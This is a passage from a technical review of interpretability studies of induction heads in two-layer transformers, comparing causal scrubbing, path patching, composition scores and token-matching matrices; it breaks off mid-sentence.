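For the previous-token head, the idealised pattern puts all of each position's attention on the position before it. Using this pattern recovered 99% of the loss difference, which is the strongest quantitative support for either of the two roles. The head's trained pattern can depend on the text, but that dependence contributes almost nothing to the model's performance.

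The induction head was harder to reduce to a rule. Redwood let it attend only to exact matches and to the first token, where induction heads attend when they have no match. In x A B y A, the second A could attend to B or to the opening x. That recovered about 65%. Redwood's induction heads also matched two tokens in a row, and adding those matches to the pattern recovered a further 10%.

About a quarter of the loss difference remained unexplained. Some of it may come from how the substitute divided attention between the first token and the matches, or among several matches, which the comment does not describe. A better division could explain more of the difference without changing the account of what the head does. The rest presumably reflects attention that exact matching doesn't cover. The 65% figure is high enough to justify the name "induction head", but exact matching isn't all the head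 does.

The comment also describes the weights, but without numbers. K-composition with the previous-token head dominates the induction head's QK circuit. The previous-token head's OV circuit copies a token's identity into a new subspace of the residual stream, and the induction head's QK circuit maps it back to the usual embedding for comparison with the current token. The induction head's OV circuit copies tokens, with some blurring between tokens of similar meaning. Redwood also found other kinds of heads, including skip-trigram heads.

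This fits the 2021 account well. But the comment is a single paragraph and doesn't give the number of models, their training data or the test text. It describes frequency only with the words "reliably" and "often", so we can't tell from it how many training runs produce exactly one head of each kind.

It also doesn't specify how Redwood ablated the heads, which could affect the percentages. If the researchers set a head's output to zero, they removed its average contribution along with the part that varies with the text. Later heads may have adapted to that average. If so, a substitute that restored only the average would get some credit, even with a poor attention pattern.

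### Restricting what the induction heads can read

The substitution test supplies the attention pattern from outside, so it can't show what determines where the induction head attends. Later in 2022, Lawrence Chan and colleagues at Redwood tested that part of the account in a two-layer model with eight heads per layer and the shortformer position scheme. They identified the heads by eye, using a short text that repeats the name "Dursley" and an extract of web text. Head 0.0 attended mostly to the previous token, and heads 1.5 and 1.6 showed induction patterns.

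They evaluated the model only on predictions made from tokens after which a simple induction rule predicts the next token better than word-pair statistics do. They did not select cases where induction gave the right answer. For a baseline, they gave the two induction heads a different text while the rest of the model received the real one. This raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213, and the percentages below are shares of that increase.

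Their method, causal scrubbing, restores the real text only along the routes through the model that are important according to the hypothesis being tested. The remaining routes still receive the other text. If the hypothesis is right, the loss should return to its original level.

In the simple account, the induction heads' queries and values come directly from the token embeddings, and their keys come from the previous-token head. The model recovered 90% of the loss when only the values were restricted to this route, 79% when only the keys were, and 51% when only the queries were. With all three restricted, it recovered 35%.

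| What the induction heads can read from the real text | Queries | Keys | Values | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple account: embeddings for queries and values, previous-token head for keys | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Also the other layer 0 heads' typical output from the current token (for keys, from the previous token) | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Also the last three tokens, for queries and keys | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
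| Also the full output of the previous-token head and three heads that attend to copies of the current token | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Last three tokens, with those three heads treated in the queries as if they attended only to the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
| The same, with a list of exceptions for the previous-token head | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

The combined figure of 35% is close to the product of the separate ones (0.51 × 0.79 × 0.90 = 0.36). The product is within two percentage points of the combined figure in every row, so the three restrictions act almost independently. The queries account for most of the shortfall.

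The first addition accounts for layer 0 heads that attend partly to the current token. Such a head writes a transformed copy of the token at that token's position. The induction heads have evidently learned to use these copies as well as the original embedding, and including them raised the total from 35% to 62%. Widening the window to three tokens, which lets the heads match on more than the preceding token, raised it to 76%.

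Heads 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 needed separate treatment because they tend to attend to every copy of the current token. At the last "Democratic" in one text, for example, head 0.2 also attended to the earlier ones. Every copy has the same embedding, so a layer 0 head writes the same thing whichever copy it attends to. But if its attention pattern is taken from another text, the head attends to the wrong positions and the information is lost. Once Chan and colleagues treated these heads as if they attended only to the current token, the queries recovered 97%.

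In the exceptions in the last row, head 0.0 doesn't behave like a standard previous-token head. At "ve" in "I've", it skips the apostrophe and attends to "I". It also behaves unusually after "a" or "an". A crude rule that sorted positions into typical and atypical raised the figure for the keys from 91% to 94%.

Most of these additions don't change the basic idea of the circuit. The induction heads still compare the current token with the token before the attended one, but they receive both tokens' identities by several routes. The simple account therefore describes the information the heads use better than it describes the connections that carry it. Chan and colleagues had also asked some of the researchers who wrote the induction-heads paper to guess the combined figure in advance. Their guesses were roughly right, so they evidently didn't think the minimal version of the circuit was complete.

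The appendix to *Causal scrubbing*, Redwood's description of the method, treats the percentages as an arithmetic aid for comparing losses and says they can exceed 100% or fall below zero. They should therefore not be read as literal fractions of an explanation. The appendix also argues for feeding a component real activations from another input, as the induction study did, because zeros or averages can put a model into states that never occur in normal use.

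A less obvious weakness is that the measure compares average losses, so a restricted model can do worse on some tokens, better on others, and still appear faithful. Readers raised this in the discussion of *Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* and asked whether comparing losses one example at a time would solve it. A second Redwood study made almost exactly this comparison.

### Tracing individual paths

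In *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) studied a model with the same design and again found the previous-token head at 0.0 and the induction heads at 1.5 and 1.6. It is very probably the model that Chan and colleagues used, so the study adds a stricter measurement but no new training run. The model may also be publicly available. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy and colleagues (2023) ran their induction experiments on a two-layer, eight-head model also trained on OpenWebText, and TransformerLens can load that model under a Redwood name.

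Path patching divides the network into paths from input to output. Paths that the hypothesis includes receive the real text, and all the others receive the same randomly chosen replacement text. For each token, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues took the absolute difference between the patched model's loss and the original's, so that increases and decreases could not cancel. They used the first 300 tokens of each of 100,000 held-out documents and counted every token, including the many where induction helps little. Replacing the text on all paths through the two induction heads changed the loss by an average of 0.702 per token, which they used as the zero point.

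By this measure, the simple account explained 28.2%. Adding the paths by which layer 0 heads rewrite a token at its own position, and some other paths from the token before the attended one, raised that to 48.6%. Letting the queries and keys use three recent tokens raised it to 55.2%.

To find out what was still missing, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues looked at the tokens on which the patched model differed most from the original. The patched model tended to do worse on tokens such as "Newport" and "Bat" (the start of the surname Batiste) when they had appeared earlier in the text. They proposed that head 1.5 also does what they call parroting, which means attending to earlier tokens that are generally likely to recur, such as parts of names, and copying them whether or not the current token matches anything.

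Parroting requires the key to contain the identity of the attended token itself. In x A B y A, the head attends to B partly because B is the kind of token that tends to recur, which the simple account does not allow for. When the researchers added the paths that carry this information to head 1.5's keys, the share explained rose from 55.2% to 73.5%, nearly as large a gain as the one from the rewritten tokens.

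The absolute measure is stricter because it correctly counts any change in loss, even an improvement, as a departure from the original model. For example, an article mentions the Newport Folk Festival and then the Newport Jazz Festival. At the second "Newport", the original model wrongly predicts "Folk" by induction. The patched model is worse at induction, so it assigns "Jazz" a higher probability and gets a lower loss. An average of ordinary losses would count this lower loss in the hypothesis's favour.

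The study also tested the 55.2% hypothesis on narrower sets of tokens. The published errors imply that it explained about 76% on the set that Chan and colleagues had used and about 46% on uncommon tokens that had already appeared in the text. Parroting would produce such a gap. However, the errors listed alongside these for the full dataset imply 44%, not the 55.2% reported elsewhere in the paper, so the exact values for the subsets are somewhat uncertain.

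### Why 99%, 65% and 35% can all be right

Scherlis's 99% and 65% measure how well the model performs when an idealised rule decides where one head attends. The test discards that head's queries and keys, so the induction head's 65% would be the same however many sources the head used to build its queries. In the test behind Chan and colleagues' 35%, heads 1.5 and 1.6 instead computed their own attention, but from only part of the information they normally receive.

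Because of the softmax, losing part of that information can greatly reduce attention to the correct position. Suppose that, in a context of 300 tokens, the correct position normally gets a score of 8 and the other 299 get 0. The correct position then receives $e^8/(e^8+299)$, or about 0.91 of the attention. If the direct embedding supplies only half of the query's useful strength, keeping that route alone lowers the score to 4 and the attention to about 0.15. The direct route favours the right token in both cases, and an idealised pattern that attends to that token would look excellent, but the head can't do its job without the other routes.

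The previous-token head reached 99% in Scherlis's test, while the simple account in the study by Chan and colleagues recovered only 79% for the keys. The difference may come from how the two tests set the head's attention. In Scherlis's test, every position attended exactly to the one before. Chan and colleagues took head 0.0's attention pattern from an unrelated text and used only the part that fell on the previous token. If the head happened to attend elsewhere at that position in the other text, the key lost its record of the preceding token. They attributed to such cases much of the loss that remained in the keys after their refinements.

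The three studies also measured their results differently. Scherlis compared each substitute with ablating a single head, while the other two disrupted both induction heads at once. Chan and colleagues scored only tokens after which induction is useful, and noted that scoring every token lowers the share recovered. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues scored every token and did not let errors cancel. The effect of these differences is clearest for the values, where the latter two studies tested the claim that the induction heads copy directly from the embedding. This recovered 90% of the loss in Chan and colleagues' test and explained 64.1% in Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' test, very probably in the same model.

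## Does the induction head read from only one previous-token head?

In the model that Elhage and colleagues analysed, two of the induction heads read from a second layer 0 head as well as the first. They had originally claimed, based on one diagram of composition scores, that the only significant composition was K-composition from a single layer 0 head. They found the second head after correcting a bug that had affected the diagram. Later work on an open model supports this finding and suggests that the second head lets an induction head match more than one token of context.

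### What a composition score measures

For a layer 0 head $h_1$ and a layer 1 head $h_2$, the K-composition score is

$$C_K = \frac{\lVert W_{QK}^{h_2}\, W_{OV}^{h_1} \rVert_F}{\lVert W_{QK}^{h_2} \rVert_F\; \lVert W_{OV}^{h_1} \rVert_F},$$

where the Frobenius norm $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score for Q-composition transposes $W_{QK}^{h_2}$, and the score for V-composition replaces it with $W_{OV}^{h_2}$. If $h_1$ writes only in directions that the keys of $h_2$ ignore, the product is zero and so is the score. The norm of a product never exceeds the product of the norms, so the score can't be higher than 1.

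Two unrelated heads score slightly above zero because random directions overlap a little. For random matrices, the expected squared score is one divided by the width of the residual stream, so at a width of 768 the score expected by chance is about 0.036. Elhage and colleagues subtracted this baseline, and most pairs of heads in their model fell well below it, so training had apparently reduced the overlap between most heads.

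The upper end of the scale is harder to interpret. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, rewrite the squared score as

$$C^2 = \sum_{i,j} p_i\, q_j\, (v_i^\top u_j)^2 .$$

For K-composition, the $u_j$ are the directions the earlier head writes to, and the $v_i$ are the directions the later head's keys read from. The weights $q_j$ and $p_i$ are the shares of each matrix's squared strength that lie in each direction, and each set sums to one. If two heads use exactly the same 64 directions, all equally strongly, the sum is $64 \times (1/64)^2 = 1/64$ and the score is only 0.125. Two heads that share only one direction score 0.5 if that direction holds half of each head's squared strength, even though their other 63 directions don't overlap.

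*Thoughts on Formalizing Composition* describes a partial remedy by Nick Turner and Jack Strand. They divide the product's norm by the largest value it could have, given how each head's strength is distributed across directions. The first pair of heads would then score 1, but the second would still score about 0.99, so a few strong directions can still dominate the result.

The score also does not depend on the earlier head's attention pattern, so a high value shows that the later head can read what the earlier one writes, but not which token that information came from.

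### The bug in the 2021 diagram

At a width of 768, $W_{QK}$ and $W_{OV}$ are both 768 × 768, but each is a product of two thin matrices and has a rank of at most 64. The Anthropic team wrote a library that keeps the thin factors separate and combines them in an order that takes little computation. Moving a factor from the front of a product to the back, which turns $AB$ into $BA$, preserves the trace and the nonzero eigenvalues but can change the Frobenius norm. The library mistakenly moved factors this way when it computed Frobenius norms.

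Two small matrices show the error:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad B = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad AB = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad BA = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Both products have trace 0, and all their eigenvalues are 0. But the Frobenius norm of $AB$ is 1, while that of $BA$ is 0.

For K-composition, the team meant to compute the norm of $W_Q^\top W_K W_O W_V$, where the first two matrices belong to the later head and the last two to the earlier one. According to Chris Olah's correction, the library instead computed the norm of either $W_K W_O W_V W_Q^\top$ or $W_V W_Q^\top W_K W_O$. Both of these products are 64 × 64, which is why the shortcut saved so much computation.

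The second version is easier to interpret. The factor $W_K W_O$ is large when the later head's keys read from the directions the earlier head writes to, which is what a composition score should detect. The factor $W_V W_Q^\top$ is large when the earlier head reads from the same directions as the later head's query. An induction circuit needs both, because it compares the current token's identity with that of an earlier token. The faulty score therefore responded strongly to induction circuits and filtered out other kinds of composition.

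In the 2 × 2 example, let $A$ stand for $W_Q^\top$ and $B$ for $W_K W_O W_V$. The query then reads the first direction of the stream, while the earlier head copies from the second. These heads compose, and the correct norm is 1, but the faulty norm is 0 because the query and the earlier head read different directions. If the earlier head also copied from the first direction, both norms would be 1.

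This weakens the original paper's answer to the worry that its argument was circular. Its answer was that a high composition score gives no reason to expect matching, which is true of the score Elhage and colleagues had intended to use. But the score they actually used already favoured pairs in which the query and the copied token occupy the same directions. Because a norm ignores sign, that score could not distinguish matching from its opposite, so the positive eigenvalues they found were still informative.

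In the corrected diagram, K-composition with the previous-token head is as important as before. The main addition is that two of the induction heads also rely on a layer 0 head that attends to the last several tokens. The bug affected no other diagram, but it may have influenced which model the team chose, since they picked this one as the simplest case of composition they could find.

Elhage and colleagues had already described a more elaborate circuit of this kind in other two-layer models. In such a circuit, the attention score from position $i$ to position $j$ has a second term:

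$$s(i,j) \approx t_i^\top W\, t_{j-1} + t_{i-1}^\top W'\, t_{j-2}.$$

The first term is the usual comparison of the current token with the one before the attended position. The second compares the tokens one step further back, using the matching matrix $W'$. This requires one layer 0 head to bring $t_{i-1}$ into the query and another to bring $t_{j-2}$ into the key. The circuit therefore uses Q-composition as well as K-composition, so a model with this circuit contradicts the second claim in two ways.

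### A link that the composition score misses

Even a correctly computed composition score can miss a second head. Yamagiwa and colleagues compared it with the projection kernel, which measures how far two subspaces overlap. For K-composition, these are the subspace in which the earlier head writes and the one from which the later head's keys read. If $\theta_i$ are the angles between them, the kernel is

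$$\mathrm{PK} = \sum_{i=1}^{64} \cos^2\theta_i .$$

The score runs from 0 for perpendicular subspaces to 64 for identical ones. It counts every direction equally, no matter how strongly the heads use it. The pair of heads above that shared all 64 directions would score 64, and the pair that shared one would score 1.

They applied both measures to the small two-layer model in TransformerLens. They selected the two layer 0 heads with the highest previous-token scores and the two layer 1 heads with the highest induction scores. Only two pairs stood out on the projection kernel, and these paired the top induction head with each of the two previous-token heads. The composition score was high for just one of those pairs, and it gave relatively larger values to many other pairs. A researcher using only the composition score could easily have concluded that this model, too, had a single previous-token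 head feeding its induction head.

The two measures of K-composition also disagree in the small version of GPT-2. Their rank correlation was 0.84 across all pairs of heads, but −0.11 among pairs in the top 3% on either measure. Selecting pairs this way lowers the correlation somewhat by itself, but these are the pairs a researcher would investigate first.

### Matching longer sequences

Overlapping weights show that a head could use a connection. Eoin Farrell, in *Induction head circuits for longer sequences*, tested what the connections do, using what is very probably the same open model. In this model, head 0.3 is the previous-token head and head 1.6 is the induction head. Head 0.0 spreads its attention over the last four or five tokens, with a peak two tokens back, and Farrell calls it the "look-back-two" head. Heads 0.3 and 0.0 are presumably the two that Yamagiwa and colleagues selected.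 (Redwood's model also had important heads numbered 0.0 and 1.6, but it is a different model and the shared numbers mean nothing.)

Farrell used sequences of random tokens with this form:

[A][X][B] … [C][X][D] … [A][X]

Both B and D have followed X once, so a head that matched only the current token would have no basis for favoring B. The token before X identifies B as the right prediction, because the last X follows A, as did the X before B. Farrell made the test harder by putting more tokens between A and B and the same ones between C and D. The model then has to use a token further back to distinguish the two cases. The length in the table counts every token from A to B, so length 2 is ordinary induction and length 3 is the sequence shown above. The results are averages over batches of 1,000 random sequences.

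| Length | Tokens from A to the final position | Tokens from A to B | Probability of B | Probability of D | Mean logit difference (B − D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.064 | 0.001 | 6.13 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 0.065 | 0.013 | 2.65 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 0.056 | 0.029 | 1.37 |
| 5 | 3 | 4 | 0.052 | 0.044 | 0.32 |
| 6 | 4 | 5 | 0.047 | 0.049 | −0.14 |

The model prefers B up to length 5, though only barely by then. A logit difference of 2.65 corresponds to odds of about 14 to 1 in favour of B, and one of 0.32 to about 1.4 to 1. (The distances follow from Farrell's definition of length. The sequence he writes out for length 5 has one more shared token than that definition allows, so the model's reach could be one token longer than the table implies.)

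The decline fits the attention pattern of head 0.0. To prefer B at length 5, the induction head needs a trace of A at the final position, three tokens later, and another at B, four tokens later. Head 0.0 can still supply both, but only weakly. At length 6, A is five tokens before B, which is at the edge of the head's range.

Farrell then used activation patching, which runs a model on two slightly different prompts and copies one component's activations from one run into the other. His second prompt replaced the last A with C, so the right answer became D. He scored each head on a scale where 0 is the logit difference on the altered prompt and 1 is the logit difference on the original. Head 1.6 mattered at every length. At length 3, heads 0.3 and 0.0 were both important. At lengths 4 and 5, head 0.0 was the most important in layer 0 and head 0.3 mattered less.

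We would expect this from the distances in the table. At length 3, A is immediately before the final token, where both layer 0 heads can attend to it. At length 4, A is two tokens before the final token, where head 0.0 attends most and head 0.3 attends very little.

The patching result is stronger evidence about queries than about keys. The two prompts differ only in one token near the end, and a transformer's activations at earlier positions can't depend on later tokens, so the activations at B and D were identical in both runs. Patching could only show how information about the last A or C reaches the final position, where the induction head computes its query. Farrell's result is therefore good evidence of Q-composition, which the 2021 paper had reported as absent from its own model. The evidence about keys is less direct. At length 3, A is two tokens before B, and head 0.3 attends little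 at that distance, so the key at B presumably depends on head 0.0.

### Does the circuit keep track of order?

Head 0.0 passes information from several tokens through the same OV circuit and adds up the results. Unless its values also contain position information, the order of the tokens is reflected only in how strongly each one contributes. The output is therefore closer to an unordered list of recent tokens than to a phrase.

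Farrell tested this with a longer sequence in which the token X1 appears four times before the end, followed twice by B and twice by X2. Each time B follows, the two tokens before X1 are A and then X2. The sequence ends with X2, A, X1, which reverses the order of A and X2, and the pair A, X1 has not occurred before. The model's logit for B was still 5.61 higher than its logit for X2.

This suggests that the order of the earlier tokens matters little, although Farrell doesn't regard the test as conclusive. It lacks a control with the same tokens in the right order, so the 5.61 result shows that the model can find a match despite the reversal, but not how much the reversal hinders it. If order is poorly preserved, "matching two tokens in a row" slightly overstates what this induction head does. It would be more accurate to say that the head matches the current token and attends more to positions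 with similar recent context.

### How the previous-token head finds the previous token

In *The previous token head and the "look-back-two" head*, Farrell separated the two sources of head 0.3's attention by running the model on random tokens with only the position embeddings, only the token embeddings, and both. The head put essentially all its attention on the previous token when it had only position embeddings, and all of it on the marker that opens the text when it had only token embeddings. With both, it divided most of its attention between those two places and gave about 0.07 each to the current token and the token two back.

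The pattern therefore comes from position, and the token embeddings blur it, probably because layer normalisation rescales the combined vector to a fixed size. If the token and position embeddings were perpendicular and equally long, each would shrink by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$ when combined. The part of the attention score that compares positions contains the position embedding twice, so it would halve. A position whose score leads the others by 6 gets about 403 times the attention weight of each after the softmax. Halving that lead to 3 would reduce the ratio to about 20.

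The same blurring lets head 0.0 attend to tokens further back. With position embeddings alone, it would give about 0.59 of its attention to the token two back, 0.28 to the previous token, 0.10 to the token three back and almost none to the rest. Adding the token embeddings spreads some attention to the current token and to the tokens four and even five back. Without that spread, the model would probably have failed Farrell's test at a shorter length.

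Farrell also found that induction fails completely when the first A is the first token, with no start marker before it. The model then gives B a probability of 0.0000072 when A returns, compared with an average of 0.055 when the pair comes just after the marker. Part of the reason may be that head 0.3 can't attend from the second position to the first with position embeddings alone, but Farrell thinks the main cause is probably that the model always had a start marker in training. Repeats of the random-token test on this model should therefore include the marker.

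His notes also suggest that the open model adds position embeddings to the residual stream, as in the standard scheme. He says that head 0.4 writes positional information and that layer 0 appears to delete the original position embeddings, which it could only do if they were in the residual stream. If so, the model could have learned an induction head that copies positions, as some heads in GPT-2 seem to do. The induction head's keys overlap strongly with both previous-token heads, which suggests that it uses K-composition anyway, but the overlap in the weights does not rule out that it also copies positions.

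### A preference for recent matches

If A appears three times, followed by B the first time and C the second, a pure token-matching rule favours neither B nor C after the third. In *'Recency bias' in an induction head*, Farrell kept the first A at position 2 and the third at position 12, and moved the second from position 4 to position 10. He averaged the results over 2,000 random sequences for each arrangement. B and C were about equally likely while the second A was at positions 4 to 7. Once it was within four tokens of the end, the probability of C rose markedly, while B's hardly changed.

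The induction head also attends more to recent tokens in random text where nothing repeats, even across 48 tokens. This trend persisted when Farrell removed the position embeddings, which had seemed the obvious cause. It also persisted when he zeroed the output of almost any seven of the eight heads in layer 0, so no single head is responsible for it.

Farrell's tentative explanation is that the outputs of most layer 0 heads get smaller later in the text. These heads spread their attention widely when the tokens are random, so each one writes roughly an average of unrelated value vectors. An average of $n$ unrelated vectors of equal length is shorter than each of them by a factor of about $\sqrt{n}$. The average therefore has about 71% of the original length at the second position and 14% at the fiftieth, so its length indicates a token's position even without a position embedding. The exception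 is head 0.7, which attends mostly to the current token and so averages much less.

This explains how the induction head could get a position signal, but not why the signal favours later tokens. Depending on the induction head's weights, smaller outputs could as easily lower a token's attention score as raise it. A gradual trend also doesn't readily explain the jump in the first experiment, which began when the second A came within four tokens of the end. Four tokens is roughly the range of the look-back-two head. At that distance, the tokens just before C and those just before the final A begin to overlap, so the circuit that matches recent context may also be raising C's score.

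The preference for recent matches made Farrell's longer sequences slightly harder, because D always came after B. It may also be why the model leaned towards D at length 6, when the look-back-two head could no longer help. But not all induction heads have this preference. Saanum (2025) gave Qwen2.5-1.5B, a much larger language model, a phrase from *Richard III* repeated seven times and found one induction head that favoured the latest repetition, one that favoured the first, and one that attended to all of them about equally.

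### What is left of the second claim

K-composition with a previous-token head has held up well. It remained after the 2021 diagram was corrected, Redwood found it in its own models, and it also appears in the weights of the open model.

The claim that the induction head reads from only one earlier head, the previous-token head, has not replicated. It fails in the model for which the Anthropic team made it, and models from two other sources don't support it. Redwood's induction heads also match two tokens in a row, and *causal scrubbing results on induction heads* showed that their queries need more than the token embeddings. In the open model, the induction head's query depends on at least two layer 0 heads. These are only a few training runs, so they can't show how often a two-layer model learns the minimal circuit.

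It is also unclear how much the look-back-two head helps the open model on ordinary text. Farrell's sequences consist of random tokens arranged so that the answer depends on longer context, which real text may rarely require. To find out, a researcher could block only what head 1.6 reads from head 0.0, measure the loss on a large sample of text, and then do the same for head 0.3.

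## Is the token-matching matrix a clean diagonal?

A composition score shows that the induction head can read what the previous-token head writes. Whether it uses that information to find matching tokens depends on the token-matching matrix,

$$W = W_E^\top\, W_{QK}^{\text{ind}}\, W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}\, W_E .$$

Each row stands for a possible current token, and each column for a possible token just before the attended position. If the row for "cat" has its largest entry in the column for "cat", a query at "cat" gives its highest score to the token that followed "cat" earlier. In a perfectly diagonal matrix, this holds for every token, and every mismatched pair scores zero.

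Elhage and colleagues reported something weaker, namely that the eigenvalues of this matrix were overwhelmingly positive for the induction heads. A matrix's eigenvalues add up to its trace, the sum of its diagonal entries, so their result means that the diagonal is positive on average. But $W$ has at most 64 nonzero eigenvalues, and they fix only the total of some 50,000 diagonal entries. Individual tokens can still go wrong, as in this two-token example:

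$$\begin{pmatrix} 4 & -3 \\ 2 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvalues, 1 and 2, are both positive, but the second token scores −1 against itself and 2 against the first token. A query at the second token would therefore attend more to the position after the first token than to the position after an earlier copy of the second. Elhage and colleagues gave the same warning about OV circuits, where a matrix with only positive eigenvalues can still make some tokens lower their own logits.

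"Clean" could therefore mean any of three things:

1. The diagonal entries are larger than the others on average.
2. Each diagonal entry is the largest in its row.
3. The entries off the diagonal are close to zero.

### Why the other entries can't all be near zero

A head with 64 dimensions compares tokens through only 64 numbers, so $W$ has rank at most 64. It therefore can't be a diagonal matrix over 50,000 tokens with no zeros on its diagonal, because that matrix would have rank 50,000.

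The rank limit also sets a minimum size for the unwanted entries. Suppose every diagonal entry of an $n \times n$ matrix equals 1, which makes the trace $n$. The trace can't exceed the sum of the singular values, and a matrix of rank $r$ has at most $r$ nonzero ones, so

$$n^2 = (\operatorname{tr} W)^2 \le r\,\lVert W \rVert_F^2 .$$

The squared entries therefore add up to at least $n^2/r$. The diagonal supplies only $n$ of that total, and the remaining $n(n-1)$ entries must supply the rest. Their root-mean-square size is at least

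$$\sqrt{\frac{n/r - 1}{n-1}},$$

which is about 0.125 for 50,000 tokens and a rank of 64. Training can move this interference between pairs of tokens, but can't remove it.

Nonzero off-diagonal entries need not do much harm, as random vectors illustrate, though trained embeddings are not random. Suppose each of 50,000 tokens has a random unit vector in 64 dimensions, and each entry of the matrix is the dot product of two tokens' vectors. Every diagonal entry is then 1. Off-diagonal entries have a typical size of 0.125, and the largest in a row is about 0.5. The largest among all 1.25 billion pairs of different tokens is about two thirds, so every token still matches itself best by a wide margin.

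When the model runs, attention is divided only among the positions in the context. With 2,048 positions, a match that scores 12.2 gets 0.99 of the attention if the others score zero. If the others instead score 12.2 times the dot products of random vectors, the match still gets about 0.97. Multiplying all the dot products by 13.6 instead of 12.2 brings its share back to 0.99.

A low-rank matrix can also have the largest entry of every row on its diagonal. Two dimensions are enough. If 50,000 tokens are evenly spaced around a unit circle, each has its largest dot product with itself, but its dot products with its two neighbours are only about 0.000000008 smaller. A softmax would therefore give the token and its neighbours almost the same weight. A count of row maxima is much more informative alongside the margin between each diagonal entry and the next largest entry in its row.

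### Evidence that the diagonal is large on average

Olsson and colleagues turned the eigenvalue test into a score for individual heads. For each head, they computed the token-matching matrix through every head in the earlier layers, weighted each matrix by how much that earlier head attends to the previous token on an example text, and took the trace of the weighted sum. They report that this trace "correlates well" with the prefix-matching score in their small attention-only models, but they give no coefficient in the text.

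The correlation links the weights to behaviour across many heads, which the 2021 paper had done for only one model. But the trace reflects only the average diagonal entry, and it can change even when the attention pattern doesn't. The softmax depends only on differences between the scores in a row, so adding 10 to every entry in one row raises the trace by 10 without affecting attention. Elhage and colleagues had noted that QK weights aren't comparable between different queries and that no way of normalising them is clearly right. Subtracting each row's mean before summing the diagonal would at least remove the effect of these shifts.

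The prefix-matching score is also a lenient test of the matrix. It uses 25 random tokens, which will seldom include two that the head might confuse. The shortest sequences in Farrell's *Induction head circuits for longer sequences* have the same limitation. There, the test compared the open two-layer model's logits for a token that had followed the current one and a token that had followed some other random token. The mean logit difference was 6.13, or odds of about 460 to 1 in favour of the right answer. That is good evidence that matching tokens score higher than typical mismatches, but it doesn't show how they compare with the closest mismatches.

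Scherlis's account of the Redwood models, in which the induction head's QK matrix maps the copied token back to its usual embedding, suggests what the entries should look like. Suppose the mapping returns a scaled copy of whatever part of the embedding fits into the heads' 64 dimensions. If $P$ projects an embedding $e_i$ onto that part, then

$$W_{ij} = \lambda\,(P e_i)^\top (P e_j)$$

for some positive number $\lambda$. Every diagonal entry is then $\lambda$ times a squared length, so none can be negative. A diagonal entry may still not be the largest in its row. If another token's projected vector is 1.5 times as long and has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the first, it scores 1.2 times as high as the true match. Scherlis gave no figures for how closely the trained weights follow this pattern.

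### How often is the diagonal entry the largest in its row?

None of the studies of two-layer language models discussed so far reports this share. Elhage and colleagues suggested the equivalent test for OV circuits, along with a looser one that requires just that the diagonal entry be among the $k$ largest, to allow for tokens that differ only in a capital letter or a leading space. Computing the share would take about 160 billion multiplications, since the matrix has 2.5 billion entries and each takes 64 once the thin factors are ready. A graphics processor can do that in seconds, one block of rows at a time.

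Song, Xu and Zhong (2024), in *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition*, measure the proportion of tokens that get the highest score from an identical token through the combined OV and QK circuits, which they call the "token matching ratio". Their model is far smaller, with one head in each of its two layers and a vocabulary of 64 tokens. They plot the ratio over training but give no final value in the main text, and they conclude that the second layer had specialised in matching tokens.

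With only 64 tokens, a 64-dimensional head can represent an exactly diagonal matrix, so even a perfect ratio would be weak evidence about a language model. The printed formula also compares each token only with itself and lower-numbered tokens. If the researchers computed it that way, random scores would give a ratio of about 7%, instead of the 1.6% expected from a comparison with the whole vocabulary. The ratio also leaves out the model's rotary position embeddings, so it describes the score at a distance of zero, whereas an induction head attends to earlier positions.

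Song and colleagues also multiplied the QK and OV matrices of the top-scoring induction and previous-token heads in GPT-2 and several larger models, and found large diagonal entries. This result fits Scherlis's account of a mapping that returns something like the original embedding. But the product's rows and columns correspond to dimensions of the residual stream rather than tokens, so it doesn't show which tokens match which.

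A result about copying in *Induction in Both Directions* (2026) shows why the missing figure for language models matters. The paper studied small masked diffusion models, which fill in hidden tokens using the text on both sides. For one induction head, the table of how each attended token changes each logit looked diagonal on a random sample of 26 tokens, but over the full vocabulary only about one token in five raised its own logit more than any other.

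Sampling can easily produce such a gap. Suppose that in every row, 100 tokens in a vocabulary of 50,000 outscore the correct one. A sample with 25 other tokens has about a 95% chance of containing none of those 100. The diagonal entry would then be the largest in about 25 of the 26 sampled rows on average, but in no row of the full table. That result concerns an OV circuit, and the QK circuit of a two-layer language model could do better or worse. But a heat map of a few dozen tokens from the token-matching matrix could mislead in the same way.

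The same study broke down the attention scores that the induction heads gave to the correct position. The term that compares neighbouring tokens through the associated layer 0 head contributed between 2.7 and 8.3, while every other term stayed below 2.4. The matching term is therefore large where the tokens match, but the researchers would need the same measurement at non-matching positions to show that it is selective.

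### What blurs the diagonal

Similar tokens probably match each other, since they tend to have similar embeddings and the heads compare only 64 dimensions of them. This remains a conjecture for the QK circuits of two-layer models. Scherlis reported some blurring between tokens of similar meaning, but in the induction head's OV circuit.

Researchers have seen heads in larger models match tokens that are similar but not identical. A 2026 post on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes a head that attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream", although "gleam" had not appeared earlier. The head's output still copies literally, so the loose matching comes from the QK circuit. In a deep model, earlier layers may have encoded the rhyme, which a two-layer attention-only model has little opportunity to do. Inexact matches in a small model are more likely to involve pairs such as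 "the" and "The", where treating the two alike may improve predictions.

Other layer 0 heads also alter the token embeddings before the induction head reads them, and here there are measurements. In *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, including these heads' typical output from the current token raised the loss recovered through the queries from 51% to 76%. The matrix that the induction head effectively uses is therefore closer to

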